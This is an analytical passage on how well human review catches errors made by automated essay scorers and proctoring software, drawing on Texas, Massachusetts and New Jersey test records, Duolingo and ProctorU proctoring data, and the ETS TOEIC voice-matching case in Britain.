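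Corsi and colleagues also tested 27 prompts on a separate set of assignments and found that the choice of prompt affected some models more than others. Gemini's root-mean-square error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Including the university's full rubric made Gemini less accurate and did not improve the other two models.

Changing the prompt can also improve one measure of accuracy while worsening another. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six language-model set-ups on about 28 university exams, using a strict and a lenient prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lenient prompt reduced the average error in the total score from 12.7 points to 8.0. But the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, which suggests that the model ranked the students less accurately.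 With so few exams, this fall could be due to chance.

Confidence thresholds have the same weakness. Raikote and colleagues tested their school-science model on questions that were not in its original training. Across successive batches, the QWK of the scores it kept fell from 0.76 to 0.41, then rose to 0.72. A programme that had checked only the first batch would have accepted much worse scores in the second.

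Most of these studies used general-purpose models on coursework or classroom answers. An engine trained on thousands of human-scored answers to one prompt may be more stable while that prompt is in use. But a programme that changes its model, prompt or test-taking population needs a new set of blind human scores, and a small set may not be enough. Corsi and colleagues compared prompts using between 27 and 87 complete assignments per university, and the rankings were too unstable to reliably choose the best prompt for each university.

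## State test records: who found the scoring errors

Texas combines most of these checks in one programme. On its school test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), an engine scores written answers, and people read the ones it scores with low confidence as well as a random sample. School districts can ask for a rescore after the results come out, and these requests raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026. In Massachusetts, one teacher's complaint in 2025 led the state to find a fault that had affected about 1,400 essays. These records come from live tests with real consequences, but they include only errors that somebody had a reason to look for.

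### How Texas scores written answers

Texas began using the engine in December 2023, after a redesign that put an essay in the reading test at every grade. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) calls the method hybrid scoring. The engine scores all answers written in English, and people then score at least 25% of them. When a person scores an answer, the person's score stands. People score all answers on the Spanish version of the test.

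The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from one round of reading tests. People scored 28% of them without seeing the engine's scores. The report seems to be the work of Cambium, the company that supplies the engine, so it isn't an independent audit. Each test had two short answers and an essay, and the essays fell into these groups:

| How essays got their scores, spring 2024 | Share |
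|---|---|
| Engine alone | 61% |
| Automatic zero from the engine, with no human reading | 10% |
| People, because the engine had low confidence | 16% |
| People, because the engine flagged the answer or its score as unusual | 4% |
| People, as part of the random check | 9% |

The automatic zeros went to essays that were blank, shorter than nine words, mostly in Spanish, mostly repeated text, mostly copied from the test, or only a refusal such as "I don't know". Most of these pupils probably deserved a zero, but the random check left their essays out, so it couldn't show how often the rules were wrong. In third grade, nearly 16% of all essays got an automatic zero. The agency's 2023 description suggests that people read such answers. The rule may have changed by the following spring, when six of the engine's nine codes for unusual answers led straight to a zero.

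Two people read each essay that goes to human scorers. Each gives up to three points for ideas and two for spelling, grammar and other conventions, so the maximum combined score is ten. If they differ by more than a point on either part, an expert scores that part and the expert's score counts double.

### What districts asked for

Districts can request rescores for themselves or for a family. They pay $50 per test if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. The table's statewide figures come from a Texas Tribune report that KSAT, a San Antonio television station, republished in October 2026. The other figures come from The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

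| Year | Requests, whole state | Scores raised, whole state | Submitted by Dallas | Raised in Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | More than 4,600 | 43% |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July (about 28%) | 5,420 | 35% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 (21%) | More than 5,100 | 34% |

The 2024 figures conflict, because Dallas alone reports more submissions than the state reports in total. The state's figure covers spring reading tests, while Dallas may have counted individual answers or included other tests. The figures for growth from 2025 to 2026 are more reliable. Requests tripled while the number of scores raised doubled, so a smaller share of requests succeeded.

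Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the increase in requests means educators who read their pupils' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, instead attributed the increase to growing awareness that districts can make these requests.

The districts' own accounts suggest that they also request rescoring to improve their state ratings. Texas gives every school and district a grade from A to F, based partly on how many pupils reach each performance level on the test. Low grades can lead to school closures or a state takeover, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Northside district says it used internal modelling to choose which schools' tests to submit.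 Another district, North East, submitted none because it decided that rescoring wouldn't improve its scores or ratings. A request may therefore mean that someone read an essay and found the score wrong, or only that a few more points would help the district's ratings.

The fee encourages this kind of selection. If p is the share of submitted tests that go up, then

cost per raised score = $50 × (1 − p) ÷ p

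That is about $97 at Dallas's 2026 success rate and about $190 at the statewide rate. Across the state, the requests that failed would have cost districts about $2.6 million if the agency charged for all of them. Success rates vary widely with how districts choose:

| Requests in 2026 | Tests submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, grades 3–8 reading | 452 | 133 changed (29%) |
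| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, high school English | 145 | 11 changed (8%) |
| Northside | 60 | 3 reached a higher performance level |
| Somerset | 4 | 3 raised |

None of these percentages is an error rate for the test as a whole.

### Rescoring without a request

Since December 2025, the state has also rescored some essays without a request, at no charge to the district. The Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that it does this when a pupil's total is within one point of the next performance level. Somerset found that the state had already rescored most of the answers its schools had wanted to query. One district told the Tribune that it therefore focused its own requests on pupils who were two points short.

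The 64,489 requests almost certainly don't include these automatic rescores. In Northside, the automatic process covered 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. If the rate was the same statewide, it would have covered more than 700,000 of the state's 3.2 million reading tests. Dallas estimates that automatic and requested rescores together improved the ratings of five of its schools, so the effect of either one alone is unclear.

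When a district requests a rescore, the score can only rise or stay the same, according to The Dallas Morning News. The agency's announcement of automatic rescoring doesn't specify whether those scores can fall. Whether they can makes little difference to performance levels, because a pupil one point below a boundary who loses a point will almost always stay in the same level, while one who gains a point moves up. Pupils just above the boundary don't get a second reading, although some may be there only because they were scored too generously.

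### Who had given the scores that went up

Of the scores that rose in 2026, the engine had given 58% and people had given 42%. Since people score only about a quarter of answers, this looks bad for them. If requests were a fair sample of all answers, we could compare the two rates of correction:

human rate ÷ machine rate = (42 ÷ 58) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) = 2.2

If people had scored 29% of the answers, their share of essays in 2024, a score from a person would be 1.8 times as likely to go up as one from the engine. The ratio would be roughly two under either assumption.

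But that comparison isn't fair, because the engine sends people the answers that are hardest to score. In spring 2024, more than half of the essays that people scored were sent to them because the engine's confidence was low. Two readers gave those essays different scores for ideas 46% of the time, averaged across grades, compared with 36% in the random sample. A second reading is therefore more likely to change a human score on such an essay, even if the first reader did nothing wrong. The engine would probably have done worse than the human readers. On low-confidence short answers, its scores matched the final human score 72% of the time, while two readers matched each other 79% of the time.

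Districts' choices about which scores to submit also distort the comparison, because the ratio of 2.2 combines how often districts submit each kind of score with how often a submitted score goes up. To separate these two rates, we would need to know how many of the 64,489 requests concerned human scores. The table shows three possibilities.

| Share of requests that concerned human scores (assumed) | Human scores raised | Engine scores raised |
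|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 16% |
| 42% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 17% | 24% |

The published split does not show whether human scores were more, less or equally likely to rise than the engine's when a rescore was requested. But the rescoring figures are not simply a count of the engine's mistakes, because people had assigned more than 5,500 of the scores that were raised.

The random sample from 2024 is a better basis for comparison, because it contains ordinary answers scored by both people and the engine. Two readers gave an essay the same score for ideas 64% of the time on average. The engine combines two statistical models, which matched a reader's score 66% and 69% of the time. Cambium had used about a sixth of these essays to retrain and check the engine, which may have improved its results slightly. Still, on ordinary essays the engine agreed with people about as well as they agreed with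 each other.

### What a raised score proves

Texas school districts used the rescoring results in a lawsuit against the state's education commissioner and lost. In his July 2025 opinion, Chief Justice Scott Brister reasoned that a rescore can show whether the engine's score matched a person's, but not necessarily which score was right.

Ordinary disagreement between scorers could explain many of the raised scores. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's total for ideas differed from the human total on about 46% of essays. If the human total was higher on half of those essays, a new human reading would raise the ideas score on about 23% of essays picked at random. In 2026, 21% of districts' rescore requests succeeded. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the essays change every year and the agency may handle rescores differently from first readings. But a success rate of about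 a fifth doesn't by itself show that the original scores were unusually bad. Because the state ignores a requested rescore if it is lower, some pupils will gain points even if neither reader made a mistake.

Rescoring may also miss real errors. A rescorer who can see the original score may correct only part of an error, as Greek teachers did with harsh scores.

A blind rescore of a random sample would help settle both points. The state could take 2,000 essays from its random check, which already have an engine score and a human score, and have experts rescore them without seeing either score. It could count how often the engine and the first readers had each scored too high or too low. An error rate near 30% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The state would need a separate sample of automatic zeros, because the random check doesn't include them.

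The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted, compared with 28% for all grades. In the previous year's random sample, the engine and the human readers differed by more than one point on the ideas score in only 7% of third-grade essays.

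An agency official told Alpine, another district with many raised scores, that such changes reflect the scoring scale and the natural variability of judging writing. That could reasonably explain a gain of one point, but not so many large gains in one grade. The pattern looks more like a fault that affected a particular essay question. The engine may have wrongly given some essays automatic zeros, for instance because it treated quotation as copying. This is a guess, but the agency could check it by counting how many of the raised scores started as automatic zeros.

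### One teacher and 1,400 essays in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, a complaint exposed a definite fault in the scoring of the state's school test, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). Each summer, the state education department (DESE) sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report anything that looks wrong. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't match their essays.

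The teacher told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three essays. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The engine had given the third essay a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six, though Boston.com doesn't report the official new score. After DESE learned of the problem, its contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. The department also rechecked scores in randomly selected batches. By early August, it had resolved what it called a temporary technical issue.

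DESE reported about 1,400 misscored essays out of 750,000, or 0.19%. It also said the errors affected one or two pupils on average in each of 145 districts. These figures don't match, because 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

The state already had people checking the engine. In grades 3 to 8, trained scorers give a second score to 10% of essays, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, a person and the engine both score every essay. Boston.com also gives the 10% figure. If the checked essays were a random sample, the sampling formula gives

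faulty essays seen = 750,000 × 0.19% × 10% = about 140

A random 10% would almost certainly include some of the 1,400 faulty essays. So unless the fault occurred after the routine check, people had probably read and scored more than a hundred of them by the time the teacher complained. The number would be higher if the fault also affected grade 10.

If so, the programme had the evidence and didn't recognise it. The fault would hardly have shown in the overall agreement figures, as in the invented example of 100,000 answers. If readers and the engine normally differ on 30% of essays, the fault would have added only about 100 disagreements to about 22,500.

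A single gap as large as zero versus six out of seven should be enough for a supervisor to look at both scores and ask what the engine had done. But DESE hasn't said how many of the 1,400 scores were that far off, and in Lowell two of the three errors were small. The routine check could also have failed to lead the department to the problem because the fault changed scores after the second readings, or because the checked essays weren't a random sample. Boston.com doesn't report the reason.

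The teacher knew how these pupils usually write, which a scorer in a testing company does not. That knowledge was independent evidence that made the zero look suspicious before anyone reread the essay. But a programme can't count on someone reporting an error. Suppose each misscored essay has a 1 in 500 chance of being reported. The chance of at least one report is then 94% if there are 1,400 such essays, but only 18% if there are 100.

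### New Jersey's plan for 2026

New Jersey has changed the amount of human scoring more than once. From about 2016, one person and one automated engine scored each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores differed widely. By 2025, the engine alone scored about 90% of essays, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*.

The state hired Cambium, which also supplies the Texas engine, for its new tests in spring 2026. Under the plan, the engine would score most essays and short answers, and people would score those it flagged as unusual or borderline. In its proposal, Cambium assumed that people would score 25% of all answers. If the programme has kept to that figure, its pupils are now more likely to have a person read their work than in 2025.

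How much human review helps depends on how the state chooses the answers to review. In Texas, about a third of the human readings in 2024 were part of the random check. A New Jersey education department spokesperson promised to check regularly that the engine's scores match human scores, but didn't give the size of any random sample. Without a random sample, the state would learn little about errors in the scores that the engine rated as high-confidence.

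Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants people to reread the writing of any student who fails an engine-scored section. This would protect students from harsh scores more reliably than waiting for complaints, and families wouldn't need to know how to appeal. Like the Texas rescoring below a boundary, it would miss students who passed because of a lenient score.

### Cost, speed and half a percent

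The Texas agency defends hybrid scoring by arguing that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, require four to five times as many human scorers, and delay the results. It also says that after all the requests in 2026, the state changed the scores on less than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests.

The state seems to have saved money, though less than estimated. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023 and saved about $9.8 million. Results also came faster, though not for every pupil. High school scores came out in June 2026 but remained preliminary until July, partly so that districts could ask for rescores. In 2025, some Dallas pupils spent weeks believing that they had failed. The district submitted 59 tests from Thomas Jefferson High School for rescoring, and 22 came back higher,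 which turned seven failures into passes and allowed one of those pupils to stay in a basketball class.

The 0.5% figure is weaker evidence because districts asked for rescores on only about 2% of the 3.2 million reading tests. Even if the state had changed every score it was asked to review, only about 2% of scores would have changed. The figure shows how often requests led to a change, but nobody knows how many of the other 98% of tests a second reader would have scored differently.

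Those tests aren't necessarily the ones with the fewest errors. About a fifth of Texas's roughly 1,200 districts and charter systems submitted requests. Dallas has the staff to analyse its results and can risk paying the fee thousands of times. The principal of Thomas Jefferson, where most pupils come from low-income families, doubts that parents would risk $50 to have a test rescored.

The agency can also find errors without a complaint. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 pupils had received extra credit after the agency's annual review of its tests. The errors came from the original scoring rules, not the scoring engine. The rules had rejected some single words, numbers and short phrases that deserved credit. An agency spokesperson gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". Content experts reviewed results from more than 1.6 million tests and raised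 the scores on 1.7% of them. The review helped about twice as many pupils as all the districts' requests that year, and it didn't depend on which schools could afford to ask. However, it also only raised scores.

Essays take longer to check than single words, so reviewing all of them this way would be expensive, but the agency could afford to review a sample. Even at $50 per test, a blind rescore of 10,000 randomly chosen tests would cost $500,000, about a twentieth of the savings the state reports from using the engine.

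## What operating records show about proctors

A proctoring company can have someone watch a recording again, just as Texas can have someone reread an essay. It can also count how often two proctors disagree and how many flags they dismiss. These records come from real exams and cover far more sessions than the experiments do. But they almost never show whether the test taker cheated, so they can rarely be used to determine whether a proctor's decision was right.

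### Strict and lenient proctors

*Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High-Stakes Assessments* (Belzak, Lockwood and Attali, 2024) examines how likely two proctors on the Duolingo English Test were to agree on whether a test taker had behaved acceptably, broken a rule or cheated. Test takers receive a certified score only if their behaviour is judged acceptable, and those found to have cheated are also suspended. One of the paper's three authors summarised the results on Duolingo's blog.

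The differences between proctors were small to moderate, and the summary compares them to those between emergency nurses judging how ill a patient is. Proctors agreed more often about cheating, which here meant plagiarism, than about broken rules such as looking away too much. This is probably because a proctor can compare a copied passage with its source, but usually can't see what a test taker is looking at off-screen.

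Even moderate differences matter to test takers, who can't choose their proctor. Statisticians often describe such differences by giving each proctor a strictness value, u:

log(odds that a proctor refuses a score) = average level + u

The values of u follow a normal curve with standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, all proctors are equally strict. Belzak and colleagues used a model of this form to analyse the planted flags. In the invented example below, an average proctor refuses a score in 5% of sessions because the test taker looked away. The strict and lenient proctors are each one standard deviation, τ, from the average.

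| Spread between proctors (invented example) | Lenient proctor | Average proctor | Strict proctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 3.1% | 5% | 8.0% |
| Variance cut by half (τ = 0.35) | 3.6% | 5% | 7.0% |
| Standard deviation cut by half (τ = 0.25) | 3.9% | 5% | 6.3% |

In the first row, the strict proctor is about two and a half times as likely as the lenient one to refuse a test taker a score for the same behaviour.

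Duolingo's proctors became more consistent. By one measure, differences in how they judged looking away fell by more than half. The lower rows of the table suggest that a fall of this size would reduce the role of luck but still leave a good deal of it.

The summary gives three likely reasons for the improvement. Duolingo retrained proctors whose decisions were unusual, such as those who judged too many people to be looking away. It introduced automated tools, including detectors for plagiarism and multiple keyboards. It also tracked the differences every month and investigated any increase. These explanations are plausible, but the records can't show how much each change contributed.

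Greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. About 90% of proctors agreed with the plagiarism detector when it reported plagiarism. If two proctors each upheld 90% of flags and picked the other 10% at random, without looking at the evidence, they would agree on 82% of flags. Tools can therefore make proctors more consistent either by giving them better evidence or by giving them all the same answer to accept. Proctors upheld half of the planted flags in the first round, which suggests that they sometimes just accept the tool's answer.

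According to Duolingo (2025), monthly reports identify proctors who use a flag unusually often or rarely, and senior proctors retrain them. Like the calibration tool that treats the majority's decision as correct, this retraining helps only if most proctors are right.

Some other figures the company tracks could be more informative. It records how often experienced proctors overturn the decisions of less experienced ones, and how many minutes a review takes, adjusted for the type of decision and its accuracy. A drop in review time might show that proctors were rushing, even if they still agreed with each other.

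A second reviewer would also make the result depend less on one person's strictness. Published accounts conflict on how many proctors review each session, but Belzak and colleagues report that only one proctor reviewed each genuine copy-typing flag in their 2025 data. This fits the account on TOEFL Resources better than the one in the technical manual, although a second proctor could have watched a session without ruling on the flag.

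### Proctors and test takers of different nationalities

Strictness can also depend on who is being judged. Belzak and colleagues' fairness study examined whether the gender, age or nationality of proctors and test takers influenced decisions about broken rules. It found no effect of gender or age, but proctors generally seemed less likely to report violations by people of similar nationality to their own and more likely to report violations by others. The researchers call this in-group/out-group bias.

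Test takers' behaviour can't explain why the difference in flag rates depends on the proctor's nationality, as long as the company assigns sessions without regard to nationality. It could explain a difference that was the same for every proctor, since test takers from one country might have broken the rules more often.

The records show that proctors from the test taker's country and proctors from elsewhere apply different standards, but not which standard is more accurate. A proctor from the same country might excuse a real violation, or might recognise a harmless habit that a foreign proctor finds suspicious.

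The bias wouldn't cancel out across the whole test unless every group had the same chance of meeting a proctor from its own group. In the planted-flag study, Belzak and colleagues report that 46% of Duolingo's proctors came from the Americas, 24% from Europe and 13% from Asia, although the test has many Chinese and Indian test takers. If the in-group effect is the same for everyone, then

gap between two groups = difference in their chance of an in-group proctor × size of the in-group effect

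Suppose that proctors refuse a score to 4% of test takers from their own continent and 6% of everyone else. They would then refuse a score to 5.1% of test takers from the Americas and 5.7% of those from Asia. This gap of 0.6 percentage points is about a third of the 2-point in-group effect.

The formula also suggests that this bias can't fully explain the 50-point gap between Western and Chinese test takers in the first round of planted flags. Even if every proctor from the Americas and Europe treated Western test takers as in-group, and no proctor treated Chinese test takers that way, the in-group effect would have to be about 71 points to produce that gap. The 50-point estimate is imprecise, but proctors probably also treated some out-groups worse than others.

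In the fairness study, Belzak and colleagues found signs of less in-group/out-group bias in decisions based on AI signals than in those based only on human evaluation, though they say this needs more research. A signal may leave less room for prejudice by giving proctors something specific to check. But proctors would also treat nationalities alike if they upheld nearly every signal, including those that wrongly flag honest people. And proctors dismissed the planted flags at very different rates for different nationalities, even though those were AI signals too.

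### A tool for reviewing where people looked

In 2024 Duolingo tried a tool for one of the judgements its proctors made less consistently. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that helps proctors find the moments when a test taker looked in a particular direction.

After the exam, a model estimates the direction of the person's gaze in individual frames of the video. The display plots each frame as a dot, with similar gaze directions close together and the current frame in red. If a proctor notices a suspicious glance, they can select the area around its dot to highlight all the matching moments in blue on the video timeline, then jump to each one to see what the person was doing.

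This design leaves the judgement to proctors but is meant to save them from watching the whole video to find every similar glance. It resembles the fact-checking display that Jain and colleagues tested, which showed people the machine's evidence without its verdict.

The plot shows only the angle of the gaze. The same angle could point to the corner of a large screen or to notes beside a small one, depending on where the camera and the person are. Shih and colleagues therefore warn against using the plot alone to decide whether someone looked away.

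Proctors also risk confirmation bias, because they start with one suspicious glance and then search for others like it. Shih and colleagues cite Belzak, Lockwood and Attali's observation that people naturally look at arbitrary spots while they think. A long recording of an honest person may well contain several similar glances. To judge whether the glances are suspicious, a proctor would need to know how often recordings of honest people contain that many.

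Eleven proctors tried the tool on 300 sessions, without affecting anyone's official result, and then answered a survey. They said they were comfortable with the tool, could understand it, could fit it into their normal work and were confident that its information was correct. These answers are useful feedback on the design, but people can be confident in a tool that misleads them. The survey didn't measure whether proctors found more suspicious glances, saved time or made better decisions.

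Shih and colleagues planned a further experiment to compare three methods: proctors working alone, software marking every frame in which the gaze passed a set angle, and proctors using the display. Other proctors would then judge, without the display, every interval that any method had marked, and the majority's decision would count as correct.

In this comparison, the judges would never see a glance that all three methods missed. Suppose a recording contains 20 real glances away from the screen. The three methods together find 14, and proctors with the display find 12 of those. Those proctors would seem to have found 86% of the glances, but the true figure would be 60%. Shih and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest more accurate tests in a controlled room with a calibrated camera and screen.

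The gaze plot in Duolingo's 2025 technical manual seems to be a version of this tool.

### Flags that nobody reviewed, and flags that reviewers dismissed

When ProctorU stopped selling software-only proctoring in 2021, it said that its customers never looked at most of the flagged sessions. It also said that customers received about 85% fewer incidents when a proctor reviewed them first. ProctorU sells proctors' time, so it has a commercial interest in these claims, and its figures don't show how many of the incidents that proctors filtered out were innocent.

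The unreviewed flags are a problem even if ProctorU's figures are only roughly right. Schools let cheats escape if they ignore the flags, and harm honest students if they treat them as proof of cheating. Either way, the promised human review depends on a teacher who may have been given no time for it.

In October 2020, nearly 9,000 people took an online version of California's bar exam, which people must pass to practise law in the state. The software flagged more than a third of them, and reviewers later cleared the great majority of those flagged.

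The number of flags alone limits how many could have been right:

share of flags that are true ≤ base rate ÷ share of sessions flagged

If 3% of the applicants cheated and the software flagged a third of all applicants, at most 9% of the flags were true. For even half of the flags to be true, at least one in six applicants would have to have cheated. So unless cheating was very common, most of the flags were false and the reviewers were right to dismiss most of them.

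But this reasoning doesn't show that they reviewed the flags well. At a base rate of 3%, someone who cleared every applicant without watching any video would have been right about at least 91% of the flags, while missing every cheat. A careful reviewer might have dismissed nearly as many, so we can't tell the two apart from the overall dismissal rate.

The same problem affects ProctorU's figure. In the invented example below, reviewers dismiss 85 of 100 flags in every row:

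| How reviewers might dismiss 85 of 100 flags | True flags | True flags dismissed | False flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor detector, accurate reviewers | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Better detector, reviewers who miss cheating | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| Poor detector, reviewers who decide at random | 15 | 13 | 13 |

In the first row, reviewers clear 85 honest people and uphold every flag against a cheat. In the second, they clear 35 cheats. In the third, 13 of the 15 people whose flags they uphold are innocent. The dismissal rate is the same in all three rows, so a company that knew only that rate could not tell them apart.

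Belzak and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in dismissals of genuine copy-typing flags after Duolingo changed its guidelines (p = .003). If the numbers of flags before and after the change were similar, a p-value that small implies roughly a thousand in each period. More flags would make the dismissal rate more precise, but they wouldn't show which dismissals were right.

### Tests with people who were asked to cheat

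When researchers stage cheating, they know who cheated, so they can measure how often it is detected. In the experiment with six staged cheats that Bulut and colleagues describe, the software flagged none and the human reviewers caught one. The 95% intervals for the detection rates are 0% to 46% for the software and less than 1% to 64% for the reviewers. The experiment is decent evidence that the software missed most cheating of the kinds the students tried, but it can't show whether the reviewers were really better.

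Duolingo describes a more elaborate exercise on its blog. It says it hired former spies, who spent months devising dozens of ways to cheat. They tried fake identity documents, deepfakes and outside help from people or chatbots. In one attempt, identical twins took the test for each other. The security team didn't know which sessions belonged to the spies, so it had no special reason to be alert. The company claims that every attack failed.

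That claim is hard to assess because Duolingo doesn't say how many attempts were made. If all n independent attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3 ÷ n. That is about 10% for 30 attempts and 1% for 300. Some of the listed successes also have little to do with detection. For instance, the spies had no opportunity to bribe a proctor, and leaked questions were of little use because each test is different. The company says the exercise revealed areas for improvement but doesn't describe them.

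The account also doesn't separate what the software caught from what the proctors caught. The exercise provides a lot of evidence about human review if proctors caught the twins after the software had passed them, but little if the software flagged every fake document and the proctors just agreed. The company could settle this by publishing what the software flagged and what the proctor decided in each staged session.

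It would also need to publish results for honest people, since a proctor who rejected everyone would stop every cheat. About 100 staged cheats would be enough to estimate a detection rate to within 10 percentage points. Wrongful accusations should be much rarer, so measuring them takes more people. If the true rate is 1%, estimating it to within half a percentage point requires about 1,500 sessions by people known to be honest. The volunteers might also behave differently from real test takers. Someone told to cheat doesn't risk losing a visa, and may look calmer than an honest applicant who does.

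## Disputed accusations where reviewers had little to check

Proctoring records seldom show whether a flagged person cheated, and outsiders rarely see them. But when an accused person disputes the finding, courts, auditors and rival experts may go back over the evidence. In one disputed case, ETS told the British government in 2014 that software had found the same voices on tens of thousands of English tests and that human listeners had confirmed the matches. The government then cancelled visas, and tribunals were still deciding appeals in 2025. The listeners could hear the recordings, but the officials who acted on their findings often had only one word on a spreadsheet. A university that relies on software to detect AI-written essays can leave its staff with similarly little to check.

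### The voice matches

From 2011, most foreign students needed to pass an approved English test to get a British visa. One approved test was ETS's Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which local centres ran for ETS. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast secretly filmed footage from two centres, which showed proxies taking the speaking test for candidates and invigilators reading out the answers to multiple-choice questions.

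ETS then used software to search its recordings for voices that appeared under more than one candidate's name. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software matched 58,464 of 66,471 tests (88%). Two trained listeners in the US separately checked each match and rejected it if they had any doubt. They confirmed 33,735 matches and rejected the other 42%. ETS also reviewed the pattern at each test centre and changed some results to fit it.

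| Class | UK tests | What ETS meant | What the Home Office did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 (58%) | Clear evidence of a proxy | Cancelled the person's visa and allowed no retake |
| Questionable | 22,476 (39%) | Doubtful, for instance because the centre had many invalid tests | Let the visa run, but required a new test and an interview for an extension |
| Released | 2,222 (4%) | Result accepted | Nothing |

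By March 2019, at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable results had left the country. The Home Office, which runs immigration, had forcibly removed 2,468 of them. Some may have left or been removed for reasons unrelated to the test.

The listeners were clearly not approving whatever the software gave them. They had some independent evidence about whether two recordings had the same speaker, because they could draw on more features of speech than the software, which measured only the resonances of the vocal tract.

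They had no such evidence about whether the person named on a recording was the speaker. Experts for both sides said in 2016 that they couldn't be completely confident in ETS's data because the audio files lacked their original time, date and location stamps. A match between two recordings also shows only that at least one of the two candidates wasn't the speaker. This hardly matters if a voice recurs on fifty tests, because at most one of those fifty people can be honest, but it matters a good deal if the voice appears on only two.

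The listeners' standards may also have shifted during the work. *DK and RK* (2022), a ruling by the Upper Tribunal, Britain's senior immigration tribunal, records that at one stage the software had flagged 33,000 results as fraudulent and people had confirmed over 80% of them. If those 33,000 were part of the final 58,464, the listeners confirmed at most about 29% of the rest. ETS may have started with the worst centres, or the listeners may have become stricter about what they confirmed.

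### How many matches were wrong

For two years the Home Office cancelled visas without asking a voice expert whether the method worked. Five civil servants had visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none of them knew the technology.

Two experts later reached very different estimates. One, hired by the National Union of Students in 2015, thought the software might misclassify between 1% and 20% of recordings and human checkers might be wrong up to 30% of the time. He suggested there could be up to 2,000 wrongful accusations. That is about 6% of the invalid results, which is 20% times 30% and assumes that the software and the listeners made errors independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the share would be nearly 10%.

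In 2016, the Home Office's expert started from a 2% error rate that ETS had found in a pilot on another of its English tests. Because the listeners had then rejected 42% of the matches, he concluded that far fewer than 1% of the accused were innocent.

The 42% rejection rate could support his conclusion or undermine it. If only 2% of the matches were false, that is about 1,170 matches. The listeners rejected 24,729, so they must have rejected more than 23,000 true ones, and people that cautious probably confirmed few false ones. But they might have rejected so many because the software was wrong far more than 2% of the time. The table shows how much his conclusion depends on these assumptions.

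| Share of matches that were false (assumed) | Share of false matches that listeners confirmed (assumed) | Wrongful findings | Share of confirmed matches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | About 120 | 0.3% |
| 2% | 58%, the same as for all matches | About 675 | 2% |
| 40% | 5% | About 1,170 | 3% |
| 20% | 30% | About 3,500 | 10% |

ETS could have narrowed this range by slipping pairs of recordings known to come from different speakers into the listeners' work. But it had no control group and had never used voice recognition on this test before. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate the listeners were, and neither could listen to many recordings.

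The government has a much stronger case that cheating was widespread. On the invalid tests, 92% of speaking scores were at the level of a fluent speaker, compared with 28% on the tests that ETS released. By April 2019, courts had convicted 25 people of organising the fraud. One gang controlled three colleges in Manchester and charged about £750 for a test that normally cost £180. The audit office agreed that cheating had probably been widespread.

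This evidence raises the odds that any given candidate cheated, even if that candidate was honest. ETS declared 1,052 of the 2,039 tests taken at the Manchester colleges invalid and the other 987 questionable, so it cleared nobody who took one.

Some results also fit the accusation badly. About 100 people with invalid tests had speaking scores too low for a student visa. If the accusation was true, someone had hired proxies with poor English for them. The Home Office replied that some visas required only low scores. But the National Audit Office found no evidence that the department had looked for innocent people among those ETS had listed. In its *Background to the report*, it said that the Home Office should have protected people who did not cheat as vigorously as it pursued those who did.

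### One student's eleven years of review

Courts became more confident in the evidence over time. In 2016 a tribunal found it only just sufficient to require an answer from the accused, and accepted the students' own accounts in that case. EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022) recounts that a group of members of parliament called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe" in 2019. Three years later, in *DK and RK*, the Upper Tribunal ruled that the same kind of evidence was "amply sufficient" to prove cheating on the balance of probabilities, meaning that cheating was more likely than not. Because of parliamentary privilege, the tribunal would not admit the group's report, but it did consider what three experts had told the group.

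The effect on one person is visible in a decision by the Upper Tribunal (2025) about a student from Bangladesh. He took a speaking test in June 2012 and got full marks. His case then went through these stages:

| Date | Who reviewed it | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ETS | Voice recordings | "Invalid" |
| November 2014 | Home Office | ETS's finding | Decided to remove him, with a right of appeal only from abroad |
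| After November 2014 | Upper Tribunal | Whether an appeal from abroad was an adequate remedy | Ruled that it was |
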